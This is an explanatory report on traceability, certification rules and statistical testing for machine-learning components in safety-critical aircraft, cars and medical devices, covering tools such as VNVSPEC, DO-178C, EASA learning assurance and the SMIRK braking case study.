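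Links to neighbouring parts can also become suspect. In Pai's taxiing aircraft, a retrained network could miss the same share of images as before but more of them in a row, so the program that confirms signs would confirm fewer.

These effects are easier to overlook when hazards and models are in separate tools. *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2023) describes the same problem for safety cases, which are hard to maintain as a system changes if safety analysis and development are disconnected. For example, a safety engineer whose argument cites E1 may never learn that M3.2 has replaced M3.1.

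### What replaces the link to code

All the detection requirements depend on the same network weights, so a matrix tracing requirements to weights would have a tick in almost every cell and be useless. Teams therefore link each requirement to the data, the training configuration and the test evidence.

A link from a requirement to training data is weaker than a link to code. Code can implement a requirement directly, but training on five thousand images of children only makes the network more likely to detect children.

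*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. It follows draft European guidance under which developers describe the operating conditions twice, once for the whole system and once in finer detail for the learned component. The component's description gives ranges and distributions, which determine what data the developers need. Each of its parameters should trace back to the corresponding system-level parameter, if there is one. Suppose an aircraft has to operate in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, but the component's description covers only up to 4. A reviewer who follows the link will notice the difference before anyone trains the network.

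Werner and colleagues describe keeping such links intact from the system's conditions down to the network as still a key challenge. They tried their approach on a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. The system relies on precalculated data that are hard to fit on certified aircraft hardware, so a neural network compresses them, with some loss. This is an easier case than detecting pedestrians, because the original data supply the right answer for every entry. The approach produced a more detailed description of the component's conditions than earlier work on the same use, which is useful but doesn't show that the network is safer.

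### A specification that runs with the tests

Links that people maintain by hand tend to go out of date. Arief, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications*, present an open-source tool called VNVSPEC that is meant to prevent this. Developers keep the requirements in files next to the program code, and each test run supplies new evidence. ("V&V" stands for verification and validation.)

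Each requirement first goes through a quality gate, a program that checks its wording against eight rules. The program flags vague terms such as "fast", escape clauses such as "as appropriate", multiple conditions in one statement, missing acceptance criteria, and passive verbs that hide who has to act. Serious problems count as errors and block the requirement, while lesser ones only produce a warning.

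The tool then builds the graph. Every link has a type, such as "derives from", "verifies", "mitigates" for hazards, or "maps to" for clauses of a standard. The tool rejects any link that would close a loop, because the verdict on each item in the loop would then depend on itself. A scanner searches the project for requirement numbers in test names and comments and creates "verifies" links from them, so developers don't have to enter every link themselves.

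Arief and colleagues illustrate this with a service that diagnoses patients from images. The user requires that the service not return a diagnosis when image quality is outside its ODD. From this they derive the requirement that the input gate must reject images with a blur metric above 0.35. To pass the test, the gate must reject every image in a set of blurred images.

Every piece of evidence is a pass, a fail or inconclusive. By default, the tool combines them strictly:

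- If any evidence is a fail, the requirement fails.
- If nothing failed but something is inconclusive, the requirement is inconclusive.
- The requirement passes only if all its evidence is a pass.

A skipped test counts as inconclusive, and so does a missing test for a requirement that should have one. If twelve tests pass and the thirteenth doesn't run, the requirement is inconclusive, even though a summary that counts only failures would show nothing wrong. The result is also inconclusive when a proof tool can't certify an image, because failing to certify it doesn't establish a violation.

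Arief and colleagues evaluated the tool by applying it to itself. In total, 449 tests check the 36 requirements in its specification, and in the latest release all 36 had passing evidence. Checking this specification took 0.54 seconds on a modest two-core machine. With 10,000 artificial requirements, building the graph took about 0.12 seconds and loading the file took about 10 seconds. At these speeds, a team could plausibly run the checks after every change.

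They also damaged each of the 36 requirements in four ways, to see whether the quality gate would notice:

| Damage | Cases detected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Added "where possible and as appropriate" | 36 |
| Removed the acceptance criteria | 36 |
| Added "fast and user-friendly" | 17 |
| Added a second "shall" clause | 0 |

The gate missed the vague words in 19 cases because the original sentence had already triggered the same rule, and the researchers counted only new findings. The gate probably does recognise these words, but more than half of the tool's own requirements already had a warning of that type. The last row shows a clear failure, because the gate is supposed to catch a requirement that combines two conditions in one sentence.

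Arief and colleagues point out that they tested their own tool on its own specification, using defects they chose. They also report that the specification caught real regressions, but their two examples are not strong evidence. In one, the specification turned an unwritten compatibility rule into a requirement. In the other, they added the requirement after the bug had appeared, and the check then kept it from coming back.

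The tool is also conventional software, so the trial on itself did not test how well the graph handles retraining. An evidence record includes the requirement, the verdict, the time, a pointer to a file and other details, but the paper mentions no field reserved for a model or dataset version. A team with a learned component would have to record the version among those details to distinguish E1 from a result for M3.2.

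### Provenance records

A version number is useful only if the team can find out what it refers to. Training the same network twice on the same data can produce different weights, because training usually starts from random values. Provenance is the record of where a dataset or model came from and what people did to it.

*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) lists what to save about data and models. Data records include the source, the collection method, who labelled the examples and when, every cleaning step, and the split into training and test sets. Model records include the architecture, the weights, the settings developers chose before training, the source code and the software environment.

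They use these records to address interpretability, a requirement that nobody knows how to measure. It means, roughly, that people can understand the patterns behind a model's predictions. From interpretability they derive a requirement to keep the development traceable, from that a requirement to save provenance, and from that a list of specific records. A tester can check each item, for example whether the pipeline saved the training data or the preprocessing steps.

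In the first experiment, the model was a straight line fitted to data. The researchers followed the saved records to repeat the work in Microsoft Excel. They removed empty data points, standardised the input and calculated the line, and got the same function. The record of the preprocessing was essential because standardising rescales the input, so someone who didn't know about that step would get a different slope from the same data.

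The second model predicted whether a person has a high income. The researchers could not recalculate its predictions by hand, so they instead saved counterfactual explanations, which are changes to the input that would change the prediction. For example, if a person worked more hours a week, the model might predict a high income instead of a low one. Many such examples together show roughly which inputs lead to which prediction.

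Vonderhaar and colleagues conclude that checking the records verifies the interpretability requirement. This is reasonable for the straight line, since anyone can use the formula to work out a prediction. The conclusion goes too far for the second model, because the check verifies only that the records exist, and the researchers did not test whether users understood the model's predictions any better. A team could save every record for a network with a hundred million weights, and the network's users might still not know why it misses a pedestrian.

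The records are still valuable for the trace graph, because the team can use them to look up what D4 and M3.1 were. Available tools make even this record-keeping harder than it should be. The tool in these experiments had no proper place for preprocessing steps, so the researchers had to store them as model parameters, which they call incorrect. Someone who later searched the records for preprocessing steps might not find them.

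### Links computed from proofs

Software can work out some of the trace links for parts of a system that engineers can model exactly. A model checker is a program that tries to prove that a property holds in every possible run of a model. It gives a counterexample if the property fails, but most model checkers give no further information when the proof succeeds.

Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016), in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, extract an inductive validity core from a successful proof. This core is a set of model elements that is enough to prove the property without the rest of the model. It is minimal if removing any one element makes the proof fail. The proof is inductive, meaning it shows that the property holds at the start and that each step preserves it.

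Their example is a small filter with three equations, which it calculates afresh at every tick from an input x:

- a = f(x, previous y), where f can be any function
- b = a if a is at least 0, and −a otherwise
- y = b + previous y, where the previous y counts as 0 at the first tick

The property is that y is never negative. The proof is short. Whatever a is, b can't be negative. At the first tick y equals b, so y isn't negative either, and after that each tick adds a b that is at least 0. To find a minimal core, a program can remove one equation at a time, let its variable take any value, and try the proof again:

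| Equation removed | Does the proof still work? |
|---|---|
| a | Yes, because b is at least 0 for every value of a |
| b | No, because b could be −5 and y would start at −5 |
| y | No, because y could take any value |

The minimal core consists of the equations for b and y, and the property is linked to those two equations. A simpler method that only tracks which variables appear in which equations would also include the equation for a, because a appears in the equation for b. In tests on a large set of models, the simpler method's lists were on average about five times as long as the minimal cores.

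If no property on the requirements list depends on the equation for a, either the equation is superfluous or a requirement is missing. The function f may be the only reason the customer wanted the filter, but "y is never negative" would still hold if f were completely wrong. Ghassabani and colleagues report several cases from their own work in which a property turned out to be weaker than its author intended.

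The function f could also be a neural network. The proof would then guarantee that y is never negative whatever the network outputs, so retraining the network wouldn't make this link suspect. This is one advantage of putting simple, exactly specified parts around a learned component. But the core treats the network as a single element and can't show which training images mattered.

A property can have more than one minimal core, in which case it has no single correct traceability matrix. Suppose a camera check and a radar check can each guarantee alone that the car brakes. A proof needs only one of them, and the tool may return either. An engineer who assumed the core listed everything important might delete the other check and lose the backup. Ghassabani and colleagues compared the cores from 13 configurations of their software. Most were nearly identical, but in the most extreme case, two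 cores for the same property shared only about 12 per cent of their combined elements.

Finding a core that is guaranteed to be minimal can be slow, and in many settings no algorithm can always do it. Ghassabani and colleagues therefore use a faster method that finds approximately minimal cores. Across 476 models, it added an average of 17 per cent to the proof time with one solver and 52 per cent with another. Where the comparison was possible, its cores were about 21 per cent larger than the minimal ones on average, though the worst was more than eight times as large as its minimal counterpart. Guaranteeing minimality added more than 30 times the original proof time. *The JKind Model Checker* (2017), which describes the software used in these experiments, later reported 31 per cent extra time and cores about 8 per cent larger than minimal.

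### Evidence that traceability helps

Creating links and keeping them current takes work, so it matters whether they help. The available studies concern conventional software.

In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015), Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed describe a controlled experiment in which 71 people repeated real maintenance tasks from two software projects, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. With links, they were 24 per cent faster on average and produced 50 per cent more correct solutions. The 50 per cent is a relative increase, as from 40 correct solutions to 60.

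The participants sketched their solutions on paper because the researchers wanted to measure problem-solving, not programming skill. The result therefore shows that links help people work out what to change, but not that the finished programs have fewer faults. The comparison also leaves out the work of creating the links.

Mäder (2015), in *The benefits of traceability during software implementation*, summarises a follow-up study with Rempel that examined defects. In medium to large open-source projects, they measured how well the existing links in each component supported a particular development activity and compared this with the component's number of defects. Mäder reports that traceability significantly affects the defect rate, but his summary doesn't give the size of the effect. The evidence is weaker than that from a controlled experiment because careful developers may both record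 more links and make fewer mistakes.

Traceability is often poor in real projects. *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mader, Jones and colleagues, 2013) examined ten submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medical devices. It found nine widespread traceability problems, which made it harder for reviewers to evaluate the products' safety in good time. The sample is small, and the study doesn't show that any of the devices were unsafe. But a seminar page from Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, describes an analysis of cars, aircraft, medical devices and space systems that also found a significant gap between the traceability that guidelines require and what manufacturers deliver.

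It is unclear how much of this carries over to learned components. Links may have helped Mäder and Egyed's participants mainly by leading them to the right place in the code, and a neural network has no such place. Links to data could still save time, for instance when a team needs to find every model it trained on mislabelled images.

### What a link leaves open

Even with every link in place, the tests can miss failures. In the medical-image example from VNVSPEC, the tool counts the user's requirement as covered through the blur requirement. But an image can be sharp and still be outside the ODD, perhaps because it is too dark or shows the wrong part of the body. The service could diagnose patients from such images even if every listed test passed.

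The blur requirement specifies the variance of the Laplacian as the blur metric. This quantity measures how strongly brightness changes at edges, so it is normally high for sharp images and low for blurred ones. Unless the developers invert it, a gate that follows the requirement will reject sharp images and accept blurred ones. The test would expose this mistake, but it contains only blurred images, so a gate that rejects every image would pass.

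According to Arief and colleagues, the tool's scanner creates a "verifies" link when it finds a requirement's number in a comment. It could therefore also create a false link from a comment saying that a test does not cover the requirement.

A trace link records that a person or program has claimed a relation between two items. Someone must judge separately whether the evidence is sufficient. In the pedestrian graph, R1 is about adults and T1 uses dummies. The link between them is correct and E1 is above the threshold, but someone still has to decide whether a dummy on a test track is similar enough to a living person at the roadside.

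## What aviation, automotive, medical and EU rules require

In regulated industries, an authority or an independent assessor may also review whether a developer's trace links and evidence are sufficient, under rules that differ between aircraft, cars and medical devices. Technical standards, unlike laws, usually aren't binding, but a regulator may accept compliance with a standard as one way of meeting the law.

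### From requirement to code in an aircraft

The main guidance for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Aviation authorities accept it as a way to meet their binding airworthiness rules. Manufacturers may propose another way, but most follow DO-178C.

A safety assessment first assigns the software a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. Above level D, they also have to maintain an unbroken chain from the system's requirements to the code. Here is an invented chain for the thrust reversers in the Warsaw accident:

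| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The reversers deploy only when the aircraft is on the ground. |
| High-level software requirement | The software commands deployment when the crew has selected it and both shock absorbers signal compression. |
| Low-level requirement | Every 10 milliseconds, set `deploy` to true if `selected`, `left` and `right` are all true, and otherwise to false. |
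| Source code | `deploy = selected && left && right;` |

The 10-millisecond figure doesn't come from the higher-level requirements. DO-178C calls such an addition a derived requirement, and developers must report it to the safety assessors in case it creates a hazard.

Developers then write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests run. Code that never runs may point to a missing test or requirement, or to a function that nobody asked for. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The line of code above needs four tests for this, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time, and the Warsaw aircraft's reverser logic could have passed all four.

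### Why learned models do not fit

If a neural network decided whether the aircraft was on the ground, its source code would be a few loops that multiply and add, and its behaviour would depend on the weights. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) examines how this affects the objectives of DO-178C. Developers can't meet the traceability objectives because nobody can trace a weight to a requirement. They also can't show that their tests cover the requirements that the trained network embodies, because nobody can read those from its weights. They can meet the code coverage objectives, but this reveals very little. In one case that the paper cites, a single randomly chosen input ran 100 per cent of a network's code.

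Developers could try to treat the weights as a configuration file, which DO-178C allows. They would then have to verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network.

The proposed solution works only at level D. Engineers train the network as part of system development and give it to the software team in place of low-level requirements. The programmers then write code that carries out the network's arithmetic. Since level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, the missing trace links no longer matter. The argument is sound as a reading of the guidance, but it depends on level D being less strict than the higher levels.

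The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started at this level too. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a level D function from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. A small neural network replaces a slower algorithm. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. In an issue paper, a document for a single project, the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The FAA plans to learn from such projects before it supports broader standards.

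### EASA's learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance instead. It calls its approach learning assurance, which means systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the trained model meets its requirements and copes with new inputs. EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), a report with the company Daedalean, sets out the steps in a diagram shaped like a W. Applied to Pai's detector for "No Entry" signs, they would look roughly like this:

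1. **Requirements.** The engineers derive the network's requirements from the system's, such as a recall of at least 0.9 per image, and describe the airports, weather and light in which they apply.
2. **Data management.** They collect and label images, look for gaps and errors, and divide the images into training, validation and test sets.
3. **Learning process management.** They choose the type of network, the training method and the performance measures.
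4. **Model training.** They train candidate networks and compare them on the validation set.
5. **Learning process verification.** They measure the chosen network on the test set and check how it responds to noise and unusual images.
6. **Model implementation.** They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, perhaps by storing the weights with fewer digits.
7. **Inference model verification and integration.** They test the converted network on that computer, since the conversion may have changed some answers.
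8. **Independent data and learning verification.** People who did not do the original work check the data and the learning process.
9. **Requirements verification.** The engineers check the finished component against the requirements from the first step, and ordinary system testing continues from there.

The W-shaped process goes down from the requirements to training, up to the first verification, down to implementation and up again to the final checks.

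Bezzecchi and colleagues describe what developers must document. The records must show which data and training runs produced each version of the model. Developers must also justify every conversion of the model between training and use on the aircraft, and if they later change the hardware, they must work out which checks to repeat. One objective requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds", limits on how much worse the network may perform on new data than on its training data. This is ambitious, and EASA supported a research project, MLEAP, to look for practical ways to meet it.

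Even with these records, EASA will initially accept only applications whose learned components are below levels A and B. It also won't lower a component's level merely because the component is part of a larger system.

### Where the aviation proposals stand

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, remains guidance, but EASA can apply it to individual projects through special conditions. According to EASA (2026), the first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, was published on 10 November 2025 and contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, but comments did not close until March 2026. AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments in September 2026. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general specifications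 to particular areas of aviation.

EASA published the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026. This version adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). It also covers advanced automation, where the user may be somewhere else or not involved at all. Comments closed on 12 August, and the text is still a proposal.

EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE International are writing ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for machine learning in aviation. Their 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. The EUROCAE working group's page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026.

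The draft covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, but only if the network stops learning before it enters service. It applies up to level C. Assurance applies to the machine learning constituent, which is one or more models plus the data processing they need. Developers would keep using the existing standards for the rest of the aircraft.

### Overarching Properties

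Some researchers want developers to argue directly that the finished product has certain properties, by whatever method suits it. Michael Holloway of NASA defined three such Overarching Properties in 2019:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- **Correctness:** the implementation is correct with respect to the defined behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions.
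- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Intent corresponds roughly to validation and correctness to verification. Innocuity addresses the kind of unwanted function that code coverage is meant to expose.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) tries the approach on a hypothetical level A system, which the ED-324 draft does not cover. The FAA sponsored the study, but it isn't FAA policy. After touchdown, three cameras feed three separate neural networks. Each network estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and the angle of its nose to that line. A filter in front of each network is meant to reject images unlike the training data. The flight management computer combines the estimates, and the autopilot steers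 the aircraft.

The argument for each property rests on premises that need their own evidence. Reviewers could check ordinary software for innocuity by looking for unnecessary code, but nobody can identify the unnecessary part of a neural network. Paul and colleagues therefore ask developers to identify every way in which the component could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, and to show that a requirement, possibly on another part of the aircraft, deals with each one. For example, if a network processes an ordinary image incorrectly, nothing inside that component can detect the mistake, so the flight management computer must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

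That rule has gaps. If low sun distorts two cameras' images in the same way, or all three networks share a blind spot, two estimates can agree on a wrong answer and the computer announces nothing. In one of the two planned modes of operation, no human is present to act on an announcement. Paul and colleagues call the redundancy a notional example, so these gaps don't refute the approach, but they show how much it depends on each premise.

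The system-level requirement has a more basic problem because it makes the system compute the angle to the centreline without mentioning distance or a permitted error. An aircraft rolling parallel to the centreline but 25 metres to one side has an angle of zero, yet it is off a 45-metre-wide runway. Under the intent property, a reviewer should reject this requirement as incomplete.

The study uses an existing network trained on 179,327 simulated images, each reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. The network's squared error on test images was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud, but 15.7 at night. This measure combines errors in distance and angle, so it doesn't show how close the aircraft would come to the runway's edge. The images came only from a camera on the right wing, while the proposed system also has cameras on the nose and left wing.

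In their premises, Paul and colleagues set out what developers must show, but not how to show it. They don't claim to have shown that the system is safe. They admit that it is hard to prove that developers have found every failure condition, and they leave open how to quantify a network's failure probability.

### Road vehicles

For automated cars, three documents supplement ISO 26262, which defines the automotive integrity levels. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, from causes such as a sensor's limited performance, an incomplete specification or foreseeable misuse. Uber's software in Tempe, which assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, would be an example of an incomplete specification.

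ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, developers change the design or restrict the car's use, then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for instance through long test drives or varied simulations. Developers have to justify the level of risk they accept, because the standard doesn't set a single level for all cars.

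ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI components. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a document that has not gone through ISO's full procedure for an international standard. Developers derive safety requirements for the component, manage its datasets, test it, monitor it in use and combine the evidence into an assurance argument. This process resembles AMLAS more than DO-178C.

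UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the US standards organisation UL, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. The standard includes long lists of prompts about hazards and weaknesses that the case should address. Developers can choose their own design and test methods, as under the Overarching Properties, but the prompts make it harder for them to leave out awkward subjects.

None of these documents is binding by itself. American carmakers certify their own vehicles under federal safety standards, which do not require compliance with any of the three. In the EU, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. A 2022 regulation also requires makers of fully automated vehicles to submit safety documentation and undergo an audit of their safety management.

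### Medical devices

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. It defines three safety classes, and Class C covers software that could contribute to death or serious injury. Developers trace system requirements to software requirements and tests. They also trace each hazardous situation to the software item involved, the cause in the software, the measure that controls the risk and the check on that measure.

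In an invented example, a program that checks brain scans for strokes could delay treatment by missing one. The software item is the neural network, the cause is poor performance on blurred scans, and the control is a gate that rejects them. Developers can trace and test the gate in the usual way. For class C software, they must also document the detailed design of each software unit, but for the network this would describe the arithmetic and not what it has learned. The same problem arises under DO-178C.

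In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises IEC 62304 but doesn't require it, and FDA guidance isn't binding either. But the law requires many devices to pass an FDA review before sale, and manufacturers must follow a quality system regulation. In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the FDA asks developers of AI-enabled software to describe the model, the data and how they separated training data from test data, and to report performance for relevant groups of patients.

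Separate FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024, covers changes such as retraining. Developers can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended modifications, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, developers can make those changes without a new submission each time. They must link each modification to the part of the method that covers it. A plan to retrain the stroke detector on scans from new hospitals would therefore have to state which tests the new version must pass.

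### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding, and its Annex IV lists the technical documentation required for high-risk systems. Developers must describe the system's purpose, design, data, testing, human oversight, risk management and plans for monitoring it in use. They must state what the system is designed to optimise for and explain any trade-offs they made to comply with the Act. Test reports must be dated and signed by the person responsible. Annex IV doesn't require a matrix linking each requirement to its tests, so a developer could supply every item without making those links clear.

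The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

The Act treats aircraft and cars separately, requiring EU lawmakers to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write rules for these industries. For aviation, Article 108 does this by amending the EU's basic aviation regulation, and it is one reason for NPA 2025-07.

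| Regime | Legal force | What developers trace | Evidence that counts | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Accepted way to meet binding rules | Requirements to code and tests | Reviews, tests and code coverage | Aviation authority or its delegates |
| EASA learning assurance | Guidance, with rules proposed | Requirements to data, training records and the installed model | Tests on separate data, robustness checks and process records | EASA |
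| ED-324/ARP6983 | Unpublished draft | System requirements to the machine learning constituent | Objectives that vary with the level | Aviation authority, if it accepts the standard |
| Overarching Properties | Research proposal | Desired behaviour and failure conditions to requirements | Any evidence that supports the premises | Aviation authority, if it accepts the argument |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Hazards and scenarios to requirements, data and tests | Scenario tests and an assurance argument | Mainly the manufacturer |
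| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Safety claims to evidence | A safety case | Independent assessor |
| IEC 62304 and FDA guidance | Voluntary, alongside binding FDA rules | Hazards to causes, controls and tests | Design records and performance tests | FDA |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties postponed | No explicit chain from requirement to test | Annex IV documentation | The developer for most listed uses, an independent body for some products |

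### Is a good process evidence of a safe product?

DO-178C relies heavily on how developers work, partly because tests alone can't establish the reliability that aviation needs. Catastrophic failures are usually limited to one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of flight. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that no feasible amount of testing could confirm this rate for software. Reviews and independent checks can find errors that tests miss. Aircraft software has also had a good safety record under this kind of guidance, although the computer scientist John Rushby argued in 2011 that nobody really knows why the guidance works so well.

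Critics reply that nobody has measured how much each prescribed activity reduces the failure rate. John McDermid and David Pumfrey made this argument about software safety standards in 2001. Developers can also follow a careful process and perfectly implement the wrong requirement, as in the Warsaw example. The criticism is stronger for learned components, because a test with one image can execute all the code, which formally meets the coverage objective without serving its purpose.

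Judging the product directly through a safety case also has a weakness, because the developer who writes it is trying to show that the system is safe and may overlook evidence that it isn't. This is Nancy Leveson's main criticism of safety cases. Fixed objectives at least require developers to do some work they might prefer to skip.

The newer texts mix both approaches. SAE International and EUROCAE describe a process built on objectives but also call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is too strong if performance means accuracy on single images, because two networks with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they fail many times in a row. EASA requires developers to qualify their training software if they rely on it as evidence, but according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the preferred approach is to rely on that software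 as little as possible and concentrate on the finished model.

Test results are more direct evidence about a learned component than process records are, but their value depends on those records. For example, a reviewer needs the records to check whether the developers kept the test recordings out of the training data.

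## Testing a learned component against its requirements

A test produces a count, such as 930 pedestrians found out of 1,000, but the requirement is about pedestrians the car hasn't met yet. Using the count to predict how often the system will miss them takes an argument about chance. For a trained network, the chance lies in which images it receives on the road, as in Pai's definition of a failure probability. A test result therefore supports a claim about failure rates only if the test cases resemble a random draw from the conditions in which the system will work.

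### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a component gets through n independent trials without a failure. If it really fails with probability p per trial, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the record must be so long that this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 100 takes 299 clean trials. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4.7/p.

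The lane-keeping car had a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. By this formula, it would have to drive 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 1,000 cars would need about 34 years, and nobody could change the software in that time, because hours driven with one version don't count as evidence for another.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers an aviation system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. The expected time to its first failure is over 1.1 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. The paper also considers fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improving trend. For one program from an earlier experiment, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding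 the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) likewise argues that it is often impossible to demonstrate that a system meets the most critical requirements.

### Three ways to shorten the test

Redundancy can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. If a car has two detectors and the hazard arises only when both fail, two rates of 10⁻⁴ per hour multiply to 10⁻⁸. Each detector then needs only 30,000 hours of testing without a failure. But the multiplication assumes that the detectors fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote once a second, where each version is wrong one time in a million. If the errors are independent, the system fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without that assumption, the probability could be anything from 0 to about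 10⁻².

Testing can't easily show that the versions fail independently either. Suppose each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and two fail together at 10⁻⁷. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and a team that took this as proof of independence would claim a joint failure rate about 300 times too low. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence predicts.

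A team can also start from prior evidence, such as reviews or the record of a similar product, and combine it with test results using Bayes' rule. The result can depend mostly on the prior. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a component never fails, and otherwise expect it to fail at 10⁻⁴ per hour. After 100,000 hours without a failure, the expected failure rate is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, well below the limit of 10⁻⁸. If they were instead 80 per cent sure that it never fails, and gave a 10 per cent chance each to rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, the same test would leave an expected rate of about 10⁻⁷, ten times the limit. The test can rule out a rate of 10⁻⁴ but hardly distinguishes 10⁻⁶ from zero, so the conclusion depends on why the engineers excluded 10⁻⁶ in the first case.

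In simulation, a team using 10,000 computers, each running ten times faster than real time, could complete 3 × 10⁸ test hours in about four months. The simulator also supplies the right answer for each scene, so people don't have to label it. This approach assumes that the car fails as often on simulated roads as on real ones. If the car mishandles a situation that occurs once in a million hours on real roads but never in the simulator, its true failure rate is at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, however many simulated hours the team adds. The National Academies list the difference between simulated and real data among the causes of errors after deployment.

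### 930 out of 1,000

Most requirements on a learned component allow some errors, so the question is how far the measured rate may be from the true one. Take a requirement of recall above 0.910, the figure from the lane-keeping study, and a test in which a detector finds 930 of 1,000 objects. For a measured recall r, the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is roughly

r − 1.645 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

With 1,000 independent objects, this is 0.93 − 0.013, or about 0.917, and the requirement passes.

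Suppose, however, that the 1,000 detections come from video of 100 pedestrians, with ten frames of each. If the detector either finds a pedestrian in all ten frames or misses them in all ten, the test contains only 100 independent results. The bound drops to 0.93 − 0.042, or about 0.89, and the requirement fails. (Exact binomial calculations give 0.915 and 0.87, with the same two verdicts.)

Frames are rarely alike to that extent, so statisticians use an effective sample size:

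n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per object, and ρ measures how strongly errors on the same object are correlated, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The example needs an effective sample size of about 440 to pass. With ten frames per pedestrian, even a ρ of 0.15 brings the effective sample size below that.

A failed test of this kind means there is too little evidence that recall is at least 0.910, not that recall is below it. The best estimate is still 0.93. To get stronger evidence, the team has to film more people, since filming the same 100 for longer would hardly help.

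The invented pedestrian detector from the trace graph fails the same check. It had to find at least 99 per cent of adults, and it detected the dummy in 994 of 1,000 approaches. That rate of 99.4 per cent is above the requirement, but its lower bound, about 98.8 per cent, is below it. To pass, the detector could have missed the dummy in at most four of the 1,000 approaches.

### SMIRK, a complete exercise in a simulator

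In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six stages of AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, and published its software, data and safety case. SMIRK runs only in a commercial driving simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC. Its operating conditions are deliberately easy, with a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

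When a car's radar indicates a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, a "safety cage" accepts or rejects the detection. The cage's main part is a second network, which compresses and reconstructs the image around the detected object. If the reconstruction is poor, the image is probably unlike the training data, so the cage rejects the detection and the car doesn't brake. This is meant to prevent "ghost braking" for objects that aren't people.

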